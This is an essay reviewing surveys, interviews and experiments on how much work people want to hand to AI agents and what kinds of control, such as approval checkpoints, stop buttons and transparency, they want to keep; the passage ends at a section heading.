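Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news article from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, misstates two of the survey's figures. It reports that 45.2% of respondents wanted an equal partnership, but that figure is the share of occupations (47 out of 104) in which H3 was the most common answer. It also reports that 45% of workers doubted AI's accuracy and reliability. In the paper, 28% of participants voiced some worry or negative feeling when describing how they might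 use AI, and 45% of those participants mentioned trust, which is about 13% of the whole sample. The share who had doubts was probably higher than 13%, since nobody had asked participants about their worries at that point, but the paper's 45% figure can't be used as an estimate for the whole sample.

In the paper, 16% of the workers who voiced a concern, or fewer than 5% of all participants, mentioned the absence of human qualities or capabilities in AI. This category included the loss of a "human touch" and of creative control, as well as the wish to keep making decisions. Stanford HAI instead describes 16% of workers as worried about a lack of human oversight.

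### A survey of everyday life and work

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 participants between April and July 2026. The survey had 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, which produced 2,601 ratings. Because everyone rated all nine areas, a difference between areas can't come from enthusiasts answering about one and sceptics about another.

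For the main question, people rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Workplace and professional support averaged 1.96, almost exactly "a moderate amount". Communication averaged 2.37, just behind travel, followed by learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93) were close to the workplace figure, and mental health was clearly lowest at 1.51.

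Across all areas, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". The share answering "the entire amount" was 11.1% for the workplace scenarios and 25.3% for communication. The scenarios don't really support the conclusion that people are more cautious about AI at work than elsewhere. The five workplace tasks were preparing expense claims, applying for jobs, screening job applicants, watching computer logs for security threats, and drafting messages about matters such as performance reviews and pay. Several of these could affect somebody's livelihood. Drafting emails, summarising meetings, translating documents and scheduling appointments all counted as communication, although they fill much of an ordinary office day.

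People in the survey seem fairly willing to hand over the most common parts of office work, and the survey does not show that they want to keep office work to themselves. Their view of expense claims in particular is unclear, because the workplace average combines ratings for receipts and hiring. Each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare individual tasks.

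People were willing to pay most for help with the workplace scenarios, even though they wanted less of that work automated than in most other areas. The median one-off payment was $15, compared with $10 across all areas. Help that leaves people in charge can evidently still be worth money to them. The workplace scenarios included job applications, so the potential gain from good help may also have been larger.

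Participants also rated how much they would trust different workers with the task, from 1 to 5. An AI agent alone averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41, and a human-AI team 3.43. Participants trusted the team about 0.4 points more than the agent alone, but barely more than the human alone. That is a reason to keep a human in the process, but the human worker in this question was someone else, so the ratings don't show whether a traveller who trusts a travel agent working with an AI would want to supervise the AI herself.

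### What predicted the wish to automate

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how strongly each answer was associated with wanting more automation, holding constant the other answers, the area of life and people's backgrounds. Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation on the 0-to-4 scale. The next strongest associations were with wanting the AI to take a leading role (0.20 per point) and having used AI for the same task before (0.16). Expecting to save money had a small positive association (0.07 per point), and fearing a less exciting or fulfilling life had a small negative one (−0.08).

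Lubars and Tan also found that trust was the best predictor seven years earlier, so this pattern has held despite a huge change in what AI can do. In both surveys, however, people rated their trust and their wish to delegate in the same sitting, which weakens this evidence. The result for AI leadership is even less informative, because wanting the AI to lead is nearly the same as wanting it to automate the task.

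Privacy concern had no detectable association with delegation once the model held trust in the agent and the other survey answers constant. Its coefficient was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.04. That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny independent association, so the small number of participants doesn't explain the result. But privacy concern could still reduce delegation indirectly, if worrying about personal data makes people trust an agent less and lower trust makes them delegate less. A model that holds trust constant would attribute that effect to trust, so the result doesn't show that employees are indifferent to what an agent reads.

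The null result for collaboration has received less attention and may be more useful. With the other answers held constant, people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want it automated any less (0.012, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.05). Wheeler and colleagues call this measure "desired collaboration", but they asked how much collaboration would be needed, as the WORKBank survey did. If the answers mostly reflected reluctance to hand tasks over, people who gave higher ratings should have wanted less automation. They didn't, which is some further evidence against reading "needed" as "wanted".

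### How many people asked for the last word

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a human keeps oversight or final authority. They base this on an open question they asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation, about how they would like the AI to perform the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight overlapping categories.

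Some answers fit the argument well. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept a review, an approval, a choice or the final decision for the person. Far more asked for help or suggestions (66.2%) or asked the AI to carry out the task itself (48.0%), and 25.6% asked for both. Asking for both is not the same as keeping authority over the task. People also often say "help me" when they want something done for them, so many in the largest category may be happy to receive a finished result.

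The other 91% would not necessarily give up control. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, and people rarely mention what they take for granted. A traveller who writes "find me a cheap flight" may never have imagined that the agent would pay for it without asking. The 8.8% includes only people who mentioned control without being asked about it, and the true share who want it could be several times higher. To find out, researchers would have to describe an agent that is about to send an email or submit a claim, and ask people whether it should stop first.

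The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, 61.9% had a positive attitude towards it, and 54% used language models at least daily. Ordinary employees might well ask for more control. But these participants also have more experience of AI's mistakes, so the results could either understate or overstate how much control ordinary employees want.

### Other countries and the wording of questions

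A limited search found no survey from outside the United States that matched WORKBank's task-by-task detail. Compare the Cloud's *Most workers use AI daily but won't hand over the controls* describes a survey of 4,200 people in nine markets, including Britain, Germany and Japan. TeamViewer, a remote-support software company with agents or related products to sell, commissioned the survey. Three quarters of employees used AI at least daily, but 61% preferred it to take no independent action, and 95% had at least some concern about systems operating without a human involved.

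On its own website, however, TeamViewer reports that 70% feel comfortable when AI acts on its own, "as long as they can step in when needed". If this is the same survey, as seems likely, at least 31% of people must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because "no independent action" sounds like a rejection of agents that nobody can stop, and "as long as they can step in" removes that worry. But a company could cite one figure to argue that staff reject autonomous agents and the other to argue that they welcome them.

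TeamViewer also asked what would make autonomous action more acceptable. Respondents most often chose security and privacy protections (39%), followed by notifications before major changes (36%), limits on what the AI can access (36%), visible activity logs (33%) and the ability to undo changes (31%). These shares are far higher than the 8.8% who brought up oversight unprompted in the American survey, but TeamViewer's respondents chose from a list, and the questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison. A notification is also a weaker form of control than an approval, because the user learns what will happen but the AI may not wait for an answer.

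In a survey by Asana, which makes project management software, workers most often favoured agents over other generative AI for organising documents (30%), finding documents (29%) and scheduling meetings (26%), according to the technology news site DIGIT. Yet 64% called agents unreliable. Digital Watch's *Staff welcome AI but call for clear boundaries* reports that respondents to a survey by Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, preferred human oversight in hiring, finance and legal work. These findings broadly fit the American results. People are readier to hand over filing and scheduling than decisions with serious consequences for someone, and they can hold that view even if they find current agents unreliable.

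### Whether preferences have moved

Agents improved greatly between early 2025, when workers answered the WORKBank survey, and late 2026, but nobody appears to have asked the same workers whether they would now hand over more. The WORKBank project page lists later work, including a test of agents on tasks that professionals want to delegate, but no second wave of the survey. Ghia and colleagues reused the questions with different workers and fewer tasks, and they don't compare their averages with WORKBank's.

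WORKBank and the survey by Wheeler and colleagues can be roughly compared because their main questions are nearly identical. In WORKBank, slightly fewer than half of tasks averaged above the midpoint of the scale. A year later, the average answer in the newer survey was about 2.1 on a scale whose midpoint is 2, so there is no sign of a dramatic shift. But the tasks, the people and the answer labels all changed, which could easily hide a moderate change in attitudes. Respondents to both surveys were also told to suppose that the AI could do the task completely. If they took that seriously, better agents shouldn't change their answers much, because they were already imagining a capable one.

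Differences between experienced and inexperienced users don't reliably predict how newcomers' views will change, because people who distrust AI are less likely to become regular users. This applies to the Workday survey, in which 95% of regular users expressed confidence in AI, compared with 36% of newcomers, although Digital Watch describes trust as growing with experience. It also applies to Wheeler and colleagues' finding about earlier use of AI for the same task, even though they adjusted for trust and general attitude. In WORKBank, people who used language models at work every day did not want clearly more automation than those who didn't use them at work, which gives little support to the idea that familiarity alone makes people want more of it. Only a study that follows the same people over time could show whether confidence grows with use or enthusiasts simply use AI more.

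The tasks people say they want to hand over also differ from those they use AI for. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten kinds of work. Among those who did each kind, the share using AI for it was lowest for maintaining records, at 25%. Yet record-keeping is prominent among the tasks that WORKBank's participants most wanted to hand over. Employees may lack permission to connect an agent to company records, or ordinary software may already handle most record-keeping. Low use therefore doesn't prove that people were insincere about wanting to hand over a task, and even where use is high, they may not have chosen it freely.

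Lee and colleagues note that surveys of this kind mostly examine what workers want AI to do, whereas employees have to work within the authority and accountability their employer has set up. A payroll clerk who wants an agent to correct pay records may feel differently once her name is on the corrections. People rated the tasks without being told who would answer for a mistake, how long checking would take, or at which step the agent would stop. Someone who chose "a moderate amount" might therefore want to do half the typing, or only to approve the result.

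## Interviews and design studies: what employees mean by control

Employees who say they want to stay in control of a task may want to approve the result, watch the work, set limits beforehand, or be able to switch the agent off. Surveys rarely separate these wishes, but an interviewer can ask which one an employee means. In the interviews and design studies so far, people mostly wanted a say at a few consequential points and enough information to use it. Some also wanted control because they already have to answer for decisions a machine makes, a reason that surveys hardly cover.

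### Approval at points of business impact

The most detailed study of what business users mean by control comes from SAP, the German business-software company. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) wanted to learn what makes an agent good to work with and to produce advice that teams building agents could use.

The researchers began with an hour-long workshop in which 21 developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists listed what they would want from an agent. Five AI specialists grouped the answers. The researchers then combined these with published design frameworks into eight principles, such as human control, reliability and transparency, each with several specific criteria. At another workshop, 22 people ranked the principles on paper. Finally, the researchers interviewed 12 people, some of them from that workshop,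 about the reasons for their rankings.

Human control ranked first, with 65% of participants placing it among their top three principles and 40% placing it at the top. Reliability and safety came second, with 60% placing them in the top three. Only about 20 people answered each question, so the five-point gap amounts to one person and is too small to conclude that business users care more about control than about reliability.

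Nearly all the interviewees (95%) said a human must always confirm before an agent makes a critical business decision, and 86% wanted to be able to intervene, override the agent or disengage it. A companion paper, *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), lists the interviewees' examples of critical decisions, including spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier, and anything that affects employees or business results. The interviewees saw themselves as starting and guiding the work "without needing to micromanage every single step".

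The SAP interviewees want a few checkpoints before consequential actions, and they fairly clearly reject approving every step. On the trip to Lisbon, such a user would probably want to approve a fare above the company's limit but let the agent search for flights without interruption. She might not ask to approve a cheap ticket if she only wants control over decisions that matter to the business. The interviewees' examples don't cover decisions that affect her own comfort.

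Only 40% of participants required that a human always remain accountable for an agent's decisions, although nearly all wanted a human to confirm the critical ones. Perhaps they took accountability for granted, or some may want authority over decisions without being held responsible for them. Paimann and colleagues don't explain this difference, and elsewhere they describe a clear need among participants to remain responsible.

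### Choosing between screens

A ranking shows what people consider important in principle, but not which features would make them prefer one product to another. To find that out, Paimann and colleagues ran a choice experiment known as a conjoint analysis. They drew 12 mock-up screens of an agent helping a logistics employee load trucks efficiently, covering every combination of three features: a stop or pause button (two versions), the amount of information about the agent's work (three versions), and a warning about doubtful recommendations (two versions).

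Each of the 107 respondents saw about 11 pairs of screens and picked the screen they preferred from each pair, for a total of 1,139 choices. Because the features vary independently, a researcher can isolate the effect of the stop button by comparing how often people choose screens with and without it, averaged over all versions of the other two features. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect. If nobody cared about the button, the effect would be zero.

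| Feature | Lowest version | Highest version | Rise in the chance of being chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A loading indicator | Status, next steps, data sources and reasoning, with an option to view details | 37.8 points | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| Accountability and warning | A standard disclaimer | The disclaimer plus a warning on low-confidence recommendations | 22.5 points | 15.9 to 28.2 |
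| Stop or pause button | Absent | Present | 5.1 points | 0.0 to 10.1 |

If both versions appeared equally often, an effect of 5.1 points means screens with a stop button won roughly 53% of the time and screens without one 47%. For the warning, the split would be about 61% to 39%.

The result for the stop button has a p-value of 0.0502, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A gap that small doesn't matter in itself, but the result is fragile. It is clearly not significant once the researchers correct for having tested several features, and it is also not significant when they drop the fastest and slowest tenth of responses. The button's true effect could be anywhere from zero to about ten points. Even ten points would be less than the lowest plausible effect of the warning, so the button very likely mattered least of the three features on these screens.

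### Why the stop button changed so few choices

In the interviews, people had stressed stop mechanisms as well as final approval. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that people who say they want control really want information, mainly because none of its screens varied whether the agent asks for confirmation before a critical decision, the kind of control people had asked for most. A stop button is a much weaker form of control, and the only one an observer has in the scheme of Feng and colleagues.

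The most transparent screens also gave employees some control, because they showed the agent's next steps. Paimann and colleagues listed knowing what steps an agent intends before it takes them as one criterion of human control. A logistics employee who can see that the agent is about to load the wrong pallet has a chance to object. If she had only a loading indicator and a stop button, she wouldn't know when to press the button.

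The features also differed in size. The best version of transparency added four kinds of information to a nearly empty screen, while that of the stop button added only one control. Splitting the information into separate features might well have produced several smaller effects.

A still picture also makes the value of a stop button harder to see. Respondents could see the extra information right away, but they had to imagine an agent misbehaving to see the point of the button. Paimann and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have understood what the button did. The agent in the scenario also made recommendations, which the employee could presumably ignore. A stop button should matter more when an agent is halfway through sending 200 emails to customers.

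The interviewees may still have overstated how much they would use a stop button, because wanting one sounds responsible and saying so takes no effort. To distinguish this from the other explanations, researchers would have to let people use a working agent that sometimes makes mistakes, with approval requests and stop buttons as separate features.

Paimann and colleagues recruited respondents inside SAP and through an outside platform, and all of them had used AI at work and were familiar with agents. Workshop participants had chosen to attend events about agents. In the interviews, experienced users cared more about speed and less about explanations than novices did. If that holds generally, detailed information might appeal even more to ordinary employees than it did to these respondents. The screens also had to follow SAP's design rules, so a clearer or more prominent button might have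 done better.

Setting limits in advance is another form of control that the experiment didn't include. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer control over what an agent may do or use, 57.9% wanted lasting records or logs of its activity, and 47.7% wanted more transparency. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time. Unlike approval requests, which increase the need for supervision, such limits reduce it.

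### What people asked for while an agent worked

People who watch a real agent have more reason to want a stop button than people looking at pictures. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people in the United States using two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most used chatbots often, but none had used this kind of agent before. Each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks, for up to 20 minutes each. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Both agents were 2025 products, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent.

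Several participants asked for a way to pause or stop the agent, or for finer control over it. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Failures did happen in the study, where 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. This fits the idea that SAP's respondents undervalued the stop button because nothing on their screens could fail. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Shome and colleagues didn't measure how much people would value a stop button compared with other features.

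Many participants had trouble telling that something was wrong. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed their own computer or the website. One participant hadn't realised that it was failing. A stop button would have been useless to these users without better information about the agent's progress, which is a good argument for the transparency that SAP's respondents preferred.

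On the holiday task, many people wanted to pick the flights themselves. Their criteria included frequent-flyer miles, the number of stops and the time of day, and these depended on one another in ways they found hard to put into an instruction. One participant complained that the agent hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool. These people mainly wanted an option that suited them, rather than protection from errors, and explaining their wishes in advance seemed harder than choosing.

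They wanted to make decisions themselves even though they found the agents easy to use. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, people who planned a holiday gave Operator an average of 88.8 and Manus 78.0. These are high scores, though the novelty of the agents may have inflated them.

Participants differed in how closely they wanted to follow the work, so any fixed level of supervision would have annoyed some of them. Some wanted regular progress reports, while others wanted only the finished result and found the logs overwhelming. Some wanted to help design every slide, and others were happy to leave the whole presentation to the agent.

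People did not always want the extra control an agent offered them, either. Operator repeatedly asked people to "take over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one of them complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

Newer agents probably freeze less and recover better, so the error figures are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. People's difficulty in stating their preferences is likely to last longer, but an agent could reduce how much they have to explain. For instance, it could show three flights and let the traveller choose, instead of expecting a perfect instruction. Shome and colleagues recommend this approach of offering choices that people can recognise and select.

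### Answering for decisions that a machine made

The SAP interviewees described the control they would like over future agents, whereas Lee and colleagues asked 16 American workers about systems they already used every day. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the researchers call management, a group that ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. These were mostly specialised systems for diagnosis, lending or scheduling, not general office agents, so the findings apply to office agents only by analogy.

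Lee and colleagues found that the AI had one of three roles, depending on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who answers for the outcome | What control means for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker | The worker | Adjusting the AI's help to their own expertise |
| Arbiter (finance) | The AI | The worker, to customers | Adding context and correcting exceptional cases |
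| Manager (management) | The AI sets the expected course | The worker, above all for departing from it | Challenging the rules and the data behind them |

A radiologist using AI as an assistant still had the authority to make "the final call" and was accountable for it, but he needed help to make it well. He mainly wanted to know when the system was likely to be unreliable, for instance because a scan didn't match the data used to build the system.

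The bank staff worked with an arbiter, an automated system that approved or refused loans. Employees then had to tell customers the decision. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two customers in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could do little more than apologise. Two branch managers thought the system had missed important circumstances in bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but they had little opportunity to record those circumstances or change the outcome.

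People in this position have a reason to want authority back that has little to do with enjoying decisions. Someone who must answer for an outcome needs to be able to justify it or change it. This is true even if the system is more accurate than she is, because a customer who is rightly refused a loan will still ask her why.

The bankers' requests were fairly modest. They wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what a customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to handle unusual cases. None of this suggests that they wanted to go back to deciding every loan, and one branch manager acknowledged that the system did their former work much faster and in greater volume. A good explanation would solve part of their problem without giving them more authority, but when the decision itself was wrong, they would need some power to override it.

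An office agent could put employees in the same position. If an agent emails a customer to refuse a refund, the customer will probably call the account manager, who may only then learn of the refusal. She might then insist on approving every refusal, even if the agent has never made a mistake. If the agent gave her the reasons and let her reverse the refusal, she might be satisfied with approving fewer of them.

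Lee and colleagues' evidence makes this motive believable but doesn't isolate it. All the arbiters were in banking, so their complaints could come from the nature of lending as much as from the split between authority and accountability, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also had no comparison group of bankers who used the same system but didn't face customers. It is still better evidence about the effect of accountability than Lubars and Tan's survey.

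When the AI acts as a manager, workers can lose authority in practice even if they formally keep it. The recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Something similar could happen with business travel if a company's agent recommends a flight and the traveller must justify in writing why she wants a different one. She still has the final approval, but disagreeing takes much more effort than agreeing, so she may come to accept flights she wouldn't have picked.

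Giving one worker more authority can make work harder for others. Crew members sometimes went back to their own way of working after the person checking on them left. A supply-chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system's output caused problems for everyone else. A traveller can change her own flight without much trouble for anyone, but overriding a shared schedule changes other people's work.

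Some employees object to the role an agent is given rather than to a particular decision it makes. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) examines agents that stand in for managers. Workers said the legitimacy of these agents depends on explicit agreements about where a company may use them. A checkpoint can't provide this control because it comes after someone has decided to use the agent.

### Review as part of the job

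Many professionals already check other people's work, and some see checking AI's work as the same kind of task. For *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held seven three-hour workshops with a total of 54 people in three American cities in July 2023, one each for advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health and software development.

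Participants were mostly happy to give AI tedious work, such as release notes or routine outlines, as long as a human reviewed the result. Many did not want it to make decisions, set strategy or form human connections. They also thought their industries could manage the review with existing procedures, so control in this sense means a sign-off that the work would need anyway. Lawyers already check the work of paralegals and junior colleagues, companies require legal and compliance approval for what they publish, and developers review each other's code.

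A litigator pointed out that a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its accuracy, and recalled an attorney who became "a national joke" after filing a brief that cited six cases an AI had invented. Like the radiologist, these lawyers have authority as well as accountability. That may be why they described review as a normal duty, while the bankers described their position as a predicament.

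Participants had concerns besides errors. One from advertising expected people to need some human oversight "no matter how good the technology gets". A photographer liked holding the camera and dealing with the person in front of it. Others worried that AI would eliminate the entry-level jobs they had started in. Losing those jobs could eventually weaken human review, since people often learn to judge routine work by doing it.

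Woodruff and colleagues at Google found that participants in their 2023 workshops expected humans to check most or all of what AI produces, whereas the SAP participants three years later focused on critical decisions. AI improved a lot in between, which may explain the difference, but the SAP participants were also mostly software professionals who already knew agents. The Google workshops also began with a presentation that covered the risks of generative AI, which may have encouraged participants to stress review.

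People may also want to reduce their supervision gradually. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. Their teams had an agent in the group chat that could schedule meetings or file bug reports without waiting for a request. More than 20 teams used it over five months. The interviewees felt that an agent should earn its autonomy step by step. Supervision would then work like a probation period, which makes sense if people are checking for errors, but less so if they want to make the choice themselves, as when picking a flight.

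### What small samples can show

Interviews are a good way to identify and understand people's reasons for wanting control. Accounts from a few bankers are enough to show that people can end up defending decisions they had no part in, and to explain why a better algorithm wouldn't necessarily help. Researchers would miss this if they only asked people in a survey how much of a task they want automated.

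Interviews are poor evidence of how common a reason is, partly because of how researchers choose participants. Qadri and colleagues looked for people with positive and negative attitudes to the agent, so the balance of opinion among their 17 interviewees doesn't show the balance among all its users. In the workshops of Woodruff and colleagues, seven or eight people sat around a table and heard each other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately. The researchers warn against generalising to whole industries.

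Even a random sample of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. If researchers picked five bank employees at random and all five had the same complaint, the share of all bank employees with that complaint could still plausibly be as low as about half. Small samples can also miss a reason altogether. If one employee in ten has a particular reason, 16 random interviews have a 19% chance of missing it, and 31 interviews have a 4% chance.

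Researchers often decide they have done enough interviews when new ones stop adding themes. Shome and colleagues cite research in which this commonly happened after 12 to 24 interviews. Reaching this point is a fair sign that a study has found the main reasons within the group it sampled, but it doesn't show how many people share each reason. Counting them would require a larger survey that asks separately about approving, watching, setting limits and stopping.

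## Experiments on control: does a say in the outcome make people accept a machine?

People in an interview can ask for control without giving anything up for it. Experimenters can test how much people value control by giving it to some and not others, or by making them pay for it. The main experiments of this kind appeared between 2014 and 2019, before AI agents could do office work, and most involve forecasts or bets for small sums. They show fairly convincingly that people are more willing to use a machine if they can change its output a little, and that some people will pay to decide for themselves. It is less certain that employees would behave the same way with an office agent.

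### Adjusting a forecast

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes smaller ones than people do. The term comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Participants staked a bonus on either an algorithm's forecasts or their own. Most chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were much more likely to choose a human, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better. This finding is narrower than a general distrust of machines, although later papers often cite it as evidence of one.

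In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested whether some control would reduce this reluctance. Participants had to predict the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model making the same predictions was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Only some could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

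| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model (288 people, university lab) | Chose the model (816 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 | not tested | 68% |

The lab figures leave out a fourth group, who had no such choice to make because they saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

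Some increase is unsurprising, because people who can adjust a forecast can also leave it alone, and those who think they can improve on the model have a good reason to prefer the adjustable version. But this reason hardly applies when they can adjust by only two percentiles. Even if they moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5, and participants in the online study earned the same bonus for any average error between 15 and 20. People who could adjust by two percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

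*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that results like this occur because people want the outcome to be partly their own doing. Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. To show that they had understood the rules, people in the group without control had to type a sentence saying that they would not be able to change the model's estimates, while people in the other groups typed that they would be able to. This may have made the restriction seem more important.

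Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the forecasts of an earlier participant instead of the model's. The option to adjust by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing that person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem reluctant to commit in advance to anyone else's judgement, whether a human's or a machine's.

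### What the adjustments did to accuracy

In both studies, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not. This was because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were, and not because of the adjustments themselves.

A third study gives clearer evidence because it assigned its 818 online participants a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them freely, and about as well as those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles. Everyone then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

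| Method chosen for the second ten forecasts | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The gap between the top two rows is too small to count as a difference. People chose their own method, so the rows also compare different kinds of people. However, the researchers decided who was offered limited adjustments and who was offered free ones, and the people offered limited adjustments made smaller errors overall.

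A limited say therefore improved accuracy by stopping people from abandoning a more accurate algorithm. That benefit disappears if they can't abandon it. Suppose a company requires its staff to use an agent for expense claims. Since no one can choose to do the claim by hand, letting staff edit the agent's figures won't make more of them use it, and it gives them a chance to introduce mistakes. The edits help only if employees know something the agent doesn't, such as that a dinner in Lisbon was with a customer. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve forecasts when the person making them has important information that the algorithm lacks.

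People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process, and limited control satisfied them about as much as complete freedom. In the second round, 30% of them chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had had no control. A period of control may have made people readier to give it up later, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because those without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so had not found out how bad their own forecasts were. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of 248 people using a working agent, found that involvement lowered users' confidence in their decisions.

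### Putting a price on the right to decide

Someone may want to adjust a forecast because she believes she can improve it, or because she values making the decision for its own sake. An experimenter has to separate these two motives.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. Their 2012 working paper describes the method in detail. Each participant had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz. She looked at ten questions from each quiz for 15 seconds apiece, and estimated the chance that she would answer each of her own correctly and that her partner would answer each of his. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates. She learned only afterwards that she would be placing bets. In each of ten bets, she chose whether to win $20 if she got a particular question right or if her partner got a different one right. The screen showed her estimates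 for both questions.

Suppose she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%. By her own estimates, betting on herself would cost her $2 in expected winnings (10% of $20). If she still bet on herself, overconfidence couldn't explain it, because her 50% estimate would already include any overconfidence.

If participants had cared only about money and acted on their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. With accurate estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves about 50% of the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for roughly six points of the gap between 50% and 64.9%, and the desire for control accounts for between eight and nine. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

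People varied widely around this average. In the working paper, which reports somewhat lower figures overall, 83 people had at least one chance to bet on themselves at a cost, and only 26 of them ever did. Almost everyone bet on the better chance when the two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, which made control cost more than $4. Control was popular when the estimates were tied and it was free. Of the 26 people who had always followed their estimates and also faced a tie, 19 bet on themselves in every tie.

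People might also have avoided betting on the partner because they knew so little about him. To test this, the researchers gave some participants more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz. With the most information, the gap between people's actual bets and those predicted from their estimates fell from 4.4 points to 0.4, but the average premium calculated person by person went up. Only 26 people took part in that version, and a handful of them repeatedly paid to avoid control, so the question remains open.

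Betting on one's own quiz answer differs slightly from making a decision, because the participant who wins control also has to do the work, as a traveller would if she refused to use an agent at all. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came closer to measuring authority. In their experiment, one player, the principal, could keep the right to choose a project and set the effort put into it, or hand that right to another person, the agent. More effort cost more but made success more likely.

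In the first stage, the principal states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her. Each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs, so she doesn't have to guess whether she or the agent would decide better. In the second stage, she puts a cash value on the same two gambles, presented as lotteries in which nobody makes a decision.

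If she cares only about the payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. Suppose instead that she values the lottery from handing over the decision at 115 points and the one from keeping control at 100 (these numbers are invented). Then she wanted a lottery worth 15 points more to her as compensation for giving up the decision. Most people in the experiment wanted some compensation of this kind. Their attitudes to risk can't explain the difference, because each person values both lotteries herself.

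These two experiments are the best evidence that some people value deciding for its own sake, but they don't fully explain why. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), links this value to a preference for self-determination and finds that dislike of paternalism is not a significant motive. If that is right, making an agent sound less bossy won't do much to make people accept it.

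In the rule for deciding when an agent should interrupt, this value was the extra term *v*. The quiz suggests that *v* is above zero for some people, but it doesn't show how large *v* would be at work. In the working paper, the average premium was between 62 cents and $1.19. If the premium stays at about a dollar whatever the task, it will rarely justify an interruption on its own. If it grows with the stakes, a premium of 8% on a $500 fare would be $40, and a traveller might want to choose her flight even if the agent knew her tastes perfectly. Every bet had the same $20 prize, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the premium grows with the stakes.

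### Tasks that seem to call for feeling

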